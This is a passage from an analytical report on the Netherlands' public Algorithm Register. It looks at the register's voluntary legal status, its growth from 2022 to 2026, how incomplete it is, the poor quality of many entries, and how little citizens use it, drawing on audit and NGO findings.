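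The officials were probably right that a bill would take years. Their objection about supervision is harder to reconcile with van Marum's statement in the letter that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision. Even without a law, the ministry would have to organise and pay for some kind of supervision, but it could not penalise an agency that stayed out of the register. The framework was also a weak substitute for a law at that point. Gemeente.nu reported in October 2026 that the framework had been largely unknown at six of the eight national organisations that government auditors examined.

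Official statements have been inconsistent since then. The revised action plan of December 2025 noted that registration was not compulsory, but in January 2026 the register's own website still said that it would become so, citing the 2022 letter. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, also expected registration to become compulsory later. The September 2025 letter is the better guide because it is more recent than the 2022 announcement and sets out the ministry's decision.

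### What the law requires in late 2026

Registration in the national register remains voluntary. The ministry's June 2026 policy letter on risk selection mentions filling the register among its plans but proposes no law requiring agencies to register their algorithms. A separate draft bill, on which the public could comment, would prescribe a standard method for determining whether an algorithm discriminates.

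The government may instead change the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how public bodies make decisions. It opened a public consultation in July 2025 and was still studying the options in June 2026, when it promised to inform parliament in October. It is unclear whether it did. A change could matter to people who would never think to consult a register. Agencies interviewed for a study of risk selection admitted that their decisions do not mention risk selection, although some were working on this. The Data Protection Authority advised in 2024 that people should be able to know about risk selection when a decision follows.

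Public bodies must already disclose some information to people affected by a decision. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that the courts require an agency to disclose in full, without being asked, the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision. The rule comes from a 2017 case about AERIUS, software that calculates nitrogen pollution in nature reserves. In 2018 the Council of State clarified that an agency does not have to publish a whole standard dataset in advance, but must provide the data that someone needs for an appeal. These duties are stronger than anything in the register, but they mainly help people who already have a decision to challenge.

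Article 49 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to register their use of most high-risk AI systems in a separate EU database before they start using them. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, the date given in *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026). The registration duty depends on the same definition of high risk, so it is unlikely to have any practical effect before then.

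Even then, the duty will not cover many algorithms that affect people. The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which excludes many algorithms with fixed rules. UHT's status tracker, which UHT classifies as impactful rather than high-risk, would probably be excluded. The Ministerie van EZ, the economics ministry, counted 21 registered algorithms among its organisations, of which only two were high-risk AI systems. The agencies that use the other 19 would still decide whether to publish them.

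## How complete is the national register, and do citizens use it?

The Algorithm Register contained 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, about 13 times as many as at its launch. But nobody knows how many algorithms Dutch public bodies use, so the total cannot show how many are missing.

### Growth since 2022

The register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, according to ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study of its users that the Interior Ministry commissioned. The IRM gave the same number for April 2023, so the register grew little at first. In March 2024 Waalwijk became the 100th organisation to publish, and the 1,000th algorithm followed in July 2025, as Digital Government reported. The count for December 2024 comes from *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), a critical assessment by Open State, a foundation that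 campaigns for open government. Later counts come from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

| Date | Entries | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 | 14 organisations had published |
| 2 December 2024 | 610 | 114 municipalities had published |
| July 2025 | 1,034 | 471 organisations affiliated |
| December 2025 | 1,306 | 491 organisations affiliated |
| 5 June 2026 | 1,450 | 513 organisations affiliated |

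Organisations can join the register without publishing any algorithms. In June 2026, 195 of the 342 municipalities had published, 90 had joined without publishing and 57 had not joined. *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), an April article on the ministry's news site, Digital Government, reports that more than 500 organisations had published algorithms, but that was the number that had joined.

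The register's growth slowed from about 54 entries a month between July and December 2025 to 27 a month over the next five months. The ministry wants the register to reach 1,600 entries in 2026, which the slower pace would just about achieve.

Although the Algorithm Register focuses on impactful algorithms and high-risk AI systems, just over half of its entries in June 2026 (757) were in the "other" category, compared with 653 impactful algorithms and 41 high-risk systems. The share of entries in the two priority categories fell from 51% in December 2024 to 48% in June 2026. The labels are also a rough guide to what matters to citizens. In spring 2026, the entries that agencies had classified as impactful included a municipal trial of Microsoft Copilot and an analysis of satellite databases to prevent radio interference.

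The number of entries varies widely between municipalities. Amsterdam had 69, Utrecht 45 and Breda two. Maastricht and Zwolle had none, while the small municipality of Asten had 13. These differences probably reflect how much effort each municipality has put into registration more than how many algorithms it uses. Amsterdam had a head start because it had kept its own register for years. It merged that register into the national one on 1 January 2025 to save on management costs.

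### How much is missing?

The best way to test the register's completeness is to compare it with a separate list of what agencies use. The Netherlands Court of Audit published such a list for AI in central government in October 2024. The 70 organisations it surveyed reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's summary. Only 5% of these, about 22 systems, were in the register.

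Some of the unregistered systems did not need to be in the register. Agencies were still experimenting with 167 of the systems, and the ministry does not expect them to register algorithms in development. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the remaining 266, the registered share would rise only to about 8%. The police reported the most systems, 23, and may have been allowed to leave some out under the law enforcement exception.

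The survey probably also missed some systems, because it relied on what organisations knew about their own software. Many ordinary IT products now contain AI, so an agency may buy AI without realising it. The Court noticed an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. No organisation reported its system as prohibited under the EU AI Act, although some of the reported systems would have fallen into that category. The survey did not cover municipalities, or algorithms too simple to count as AI.

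The register has more than doubled since then, so the 5% figure is out of date. But the number of algorithms in use has probably grown too. The research organisation TNO found in 2024 that government use of AI had increased 1.5 times since 2021, especially in municipalities.

Open State tried to estimate the register's completeness for the whole public sector. It used an estimate by the developers of the human rights impact assessment that a public body has ten impactful algorithms on average, which gives 16,000 across 1,600 public bodies. The register contained 286 of these in December 2024, or just under 2%. With the same estimate, the June 2026 figure would be about 4%, including high-risk systems.

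That calculation depends heavily on the average of ten. The developers expected about five algorithms in a smaller municipality and 20 to 30 in a large executive agency, and some public bodies have none. Open State's total also includes algorithms in development. If the true average were three, the register would still have contained only about 14% of impactful algorithms in June 2026.

Agencies' own inventories would be a firmer basis for judging the register's completeness, but many agencies took years to complete them. The Ministry of Economic Affairs gave its organisations until the end of 2025 to finish their inventories and publish all their high-risk systems and at least one impactful algorithm, if they had any. By 2025 Customs had identified 48 impactful algorithms and published all of them. Dienst Toeslagen, the office that pays childcare benefit, had identified 26 clusters of impactful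 algorithms but published only five algorithms, partly because it was short of staff.

One algorithm still missing from the register is "Persoonlijk begeleiden" ("personal guidance"), which Dienst Toeslagen has used since 2022 to find parents on childcare benefit who may have to repay a lot of money. The office can then offer them a personal adviser who helps them report changes in income or living situation on time. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit found serious flaws. Colleagues who look for abuse could read advisers' notes, so what parents said in confidence could be used against them. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which relays reporting by de Volkskrant, says the office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered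 it.

### Bought software and deliberate omissions

In October 2026 the Interior Ministry published two studies it had commissioned from the Central Government Audit Service (ADR), the government's internal auditor. For one, the ADR examined 37 register entries from ten national organisations. Five of the ten had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot, Gemeente.nu reports. The problem may be greater in municipalities, which often use suppliers' software.

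Other gaps are deliberate. A November letter from the ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025) explains that an agency may leave out an algorithm, or omit risk indicators that people could manipulate, if it can justify the exception. Staff at the competition authority, ACM, told Digital Government that for some algorithms they describe the technical workings but leave out sources and specific methods, because full disclosure could undermine supervision. This seems a sensible compromise, since the public still learns that the algorithm exists.

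### Are the entries any good?

Janssen (2023) made the first detailed measurement in a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, and found that 55% of all fields were empty. Utrecht had left 83% of its fields blank. The supplier's name and a description of the human rights impact assessment were each missing from 98% of entries. One algorithm was listed as not using the population register, but it did according to the explanation in the next field.

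Janssen also checked whether agencies had filled in certain fields correctly. Only 10% of entries passed for dates, 9% for web links and 22% for email addresses. The test appears to count blank fields as errors, which makes these results look worse than they are. Agencies left the link field empty in 89% of entries, so most of the links they did provide must have been valid.

Other figures in the thesis also call for caution. Janssen gives the register's size as about 160 algorithms, but the percentages fit a dataset of 117. According to the abstract, a third of entries were too difficult for the average citizen, but according to the results section, only a third of the texts were readable. The finding that about half the fields were empty is more reliable, and the people ICTU interviewed that year made the same complaint.

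The ADR's study suggests that the basics have improved since then, as agencies had almost always filled in the administrative fields properly. But most of the substantive fields did not follow the ministry's publication standard. Agencies listed almost only advantages under "considerations". The auditors judged that outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

One register description from the spring of 2026 reads, in full, "Support tool for programmers". Another short description from that spring describes a high-risk recruitment system as providing "objective, explainable and legally compliant recommendations", which sounds more like a supplier's brochure than a public body's account of its own choices. The field for impact assessments in that entry is blank.

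Many entries report no impact assessment. In December 2024, Open State found that 127 of 610 entries reported a data protection impact assessment and 15 reported a human rights impact assessment. The ADR found the impact assessment field empty in two thirds of its sample. In mid-April 2026, the field was blank in seven of the ten most recently changed entries. Readers cannot tell whether an agency skipped the assessment or carried it out without reporting it.

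The ADR's sample covered under 3% of the register and included no municipalities, which had published 70% of all entries by December 2024. Some municipalities may do better. Groningen won an award for the best-described algorithm, and Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* presents it as an example for others still struggling with registration.

### Do citizens use it?

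There is little evidence that citizens use the register. The public dashboard counts entries and organisations but not visitors. ICTU's researcher, who belonged to the register's project team, interviewed 50 people in 43 conversations in May and June 2023. Only four of those conversations were with citizens, and the others were mainly with regulators, academics, campaign groups, officials and companies. The team had also spent two days talking to people in libraries in January 2023.

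Most of the 50 interviewees found the website clear, easy and reliable, and 27 thought it worked well. But many could not find the full list of algorithms without the researcher's help. A search for "parkeren" (to park) returned nothing, although "parkeer" produced results. Interviewees also could not combine a subject with a city in one search. The ministry planned to fix such problems and repeat the research, so these complaints may no longer apply.

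Some interviewees pointed out that people with a problem often know which organisation they are dealing with but not the name of the algorithm. This difficulty is more basic, and a better search function would not solve it.

Even citizens who find the right register entry may not get an answer to their question. Open State describes a man, under the pseudonym de Blauw, who wanted to know why his flat had a higher official value than other flats of the same size in his building. The municipality's online platform sent him from one place to another, and when he phoned, an official said there was nothing they could do. His objection made progress only after he went to the Ombudsman, and he never got an explanation. A register entry could have shown him which data the valuation algorithm used, but not why it had valued his flat differently from his neighbours'.

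Open State therefore distinguishes between transparency for individuals and transparency about whole systems. With its research partner The Green Land, it interviewed experts, organised a citizens' panel and developed a "five-star" model to help agencies make their algorithms more transparent step by step. Commitments 7 to 9 of the revised action plan focus on the practical information for individuals that Waag Futurelab had found lacking.

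Open State's director, Serv Wiemers, goes further and says a government should not use an algorithm that it cannot, will not or may not explain to residents. This is a good rule for decisions about benefits or parking fines, where people need reasons to object. It is too strict for supervision if "explain" means full disclosure, because it would rule out algorithms such as the ACM's even when there is a legitimate reason to keep a few details secret.

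Citizens may benefit indirectly when others use the register on their behalf. The digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom used it in a study of how the ten largest municipalities comply with data protection law (Bagchi, 2025, *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*). Professional readers can cope with technical language and know what to look for. They are also more likely to notice a blank field and ask the agency about it. But they still depend on agencies to publish their algorithms in the register.

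### The case for the register

The Interior Ministry's main defence is that persuasion and support are working. The register grew from 610 to 1,450 entries in 18 months without a legal obligation to register. Suzie Kewal, who heads the ministry's AI and algorithm policy, calls registration "just the starting point" for a discussion about safeguards and about whether an agency should stop using certain algorithms. She also argues that it gives regulators somewhere to begin. The ministry itself asked for the ADR's study of register entries, to find out where agencies needed more help.

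Support can help organisations that are willing but inexperienced. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that public bodies are often more open about algorithms than other organisations, but that smaller organisations tend to lag behind because they lack capacity. It has urged the new cabinet to invest in the register, the Algorithm Framework and regulators. This is a reason to expand the register, but also a warning that encouragement alone will not be enough. Dienst Toeslagen is a harder case for the ministry because it has had strong reason to be open since the childcare benefits scandal, yet still has not registered an algorithm it has used for four years.

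Another defence is that filling in an entry makes an agency examine its own work. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, says that being open about an algorithm pushes an organisation to stay critical and keep checking it against the law. Consultancies make a similar argument, but they also sell help with inventories and assessments. Open State also argues in its summary that transparency helps organisations handle algorithms responsibly, and it invites readers to contact the foundation or The Green Land about putting the five-star model into practice.

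The argument is plausible, since an agency cannot control algorithms it has never listed. For example, asking who registers bought software exposed a gap in half the organisations the ADR examined. But agencies that leave the assessment field blank and mention no disadvantages have shown little self-examination.

In its other study, of the Algorithm Framework, the ADR looked at eight national organisations, including the tax office, the employee insurance agency (UWV) and the child protection board. Only three could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Staff who develop and manage algorithms found the framework too complex. It also concentrates on AI and is less useful for other kinds of algorithm, such as automated risk selection.

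The ADR recommended a decision tree to show agencies which requirements apply to their type of algorithm at each stage. It also pointed to one organisation that assigns responsibility for each algorithm, not only for the organisation as a whole. This takes more work, but it brings accountability closer to the people who use the algorithm.
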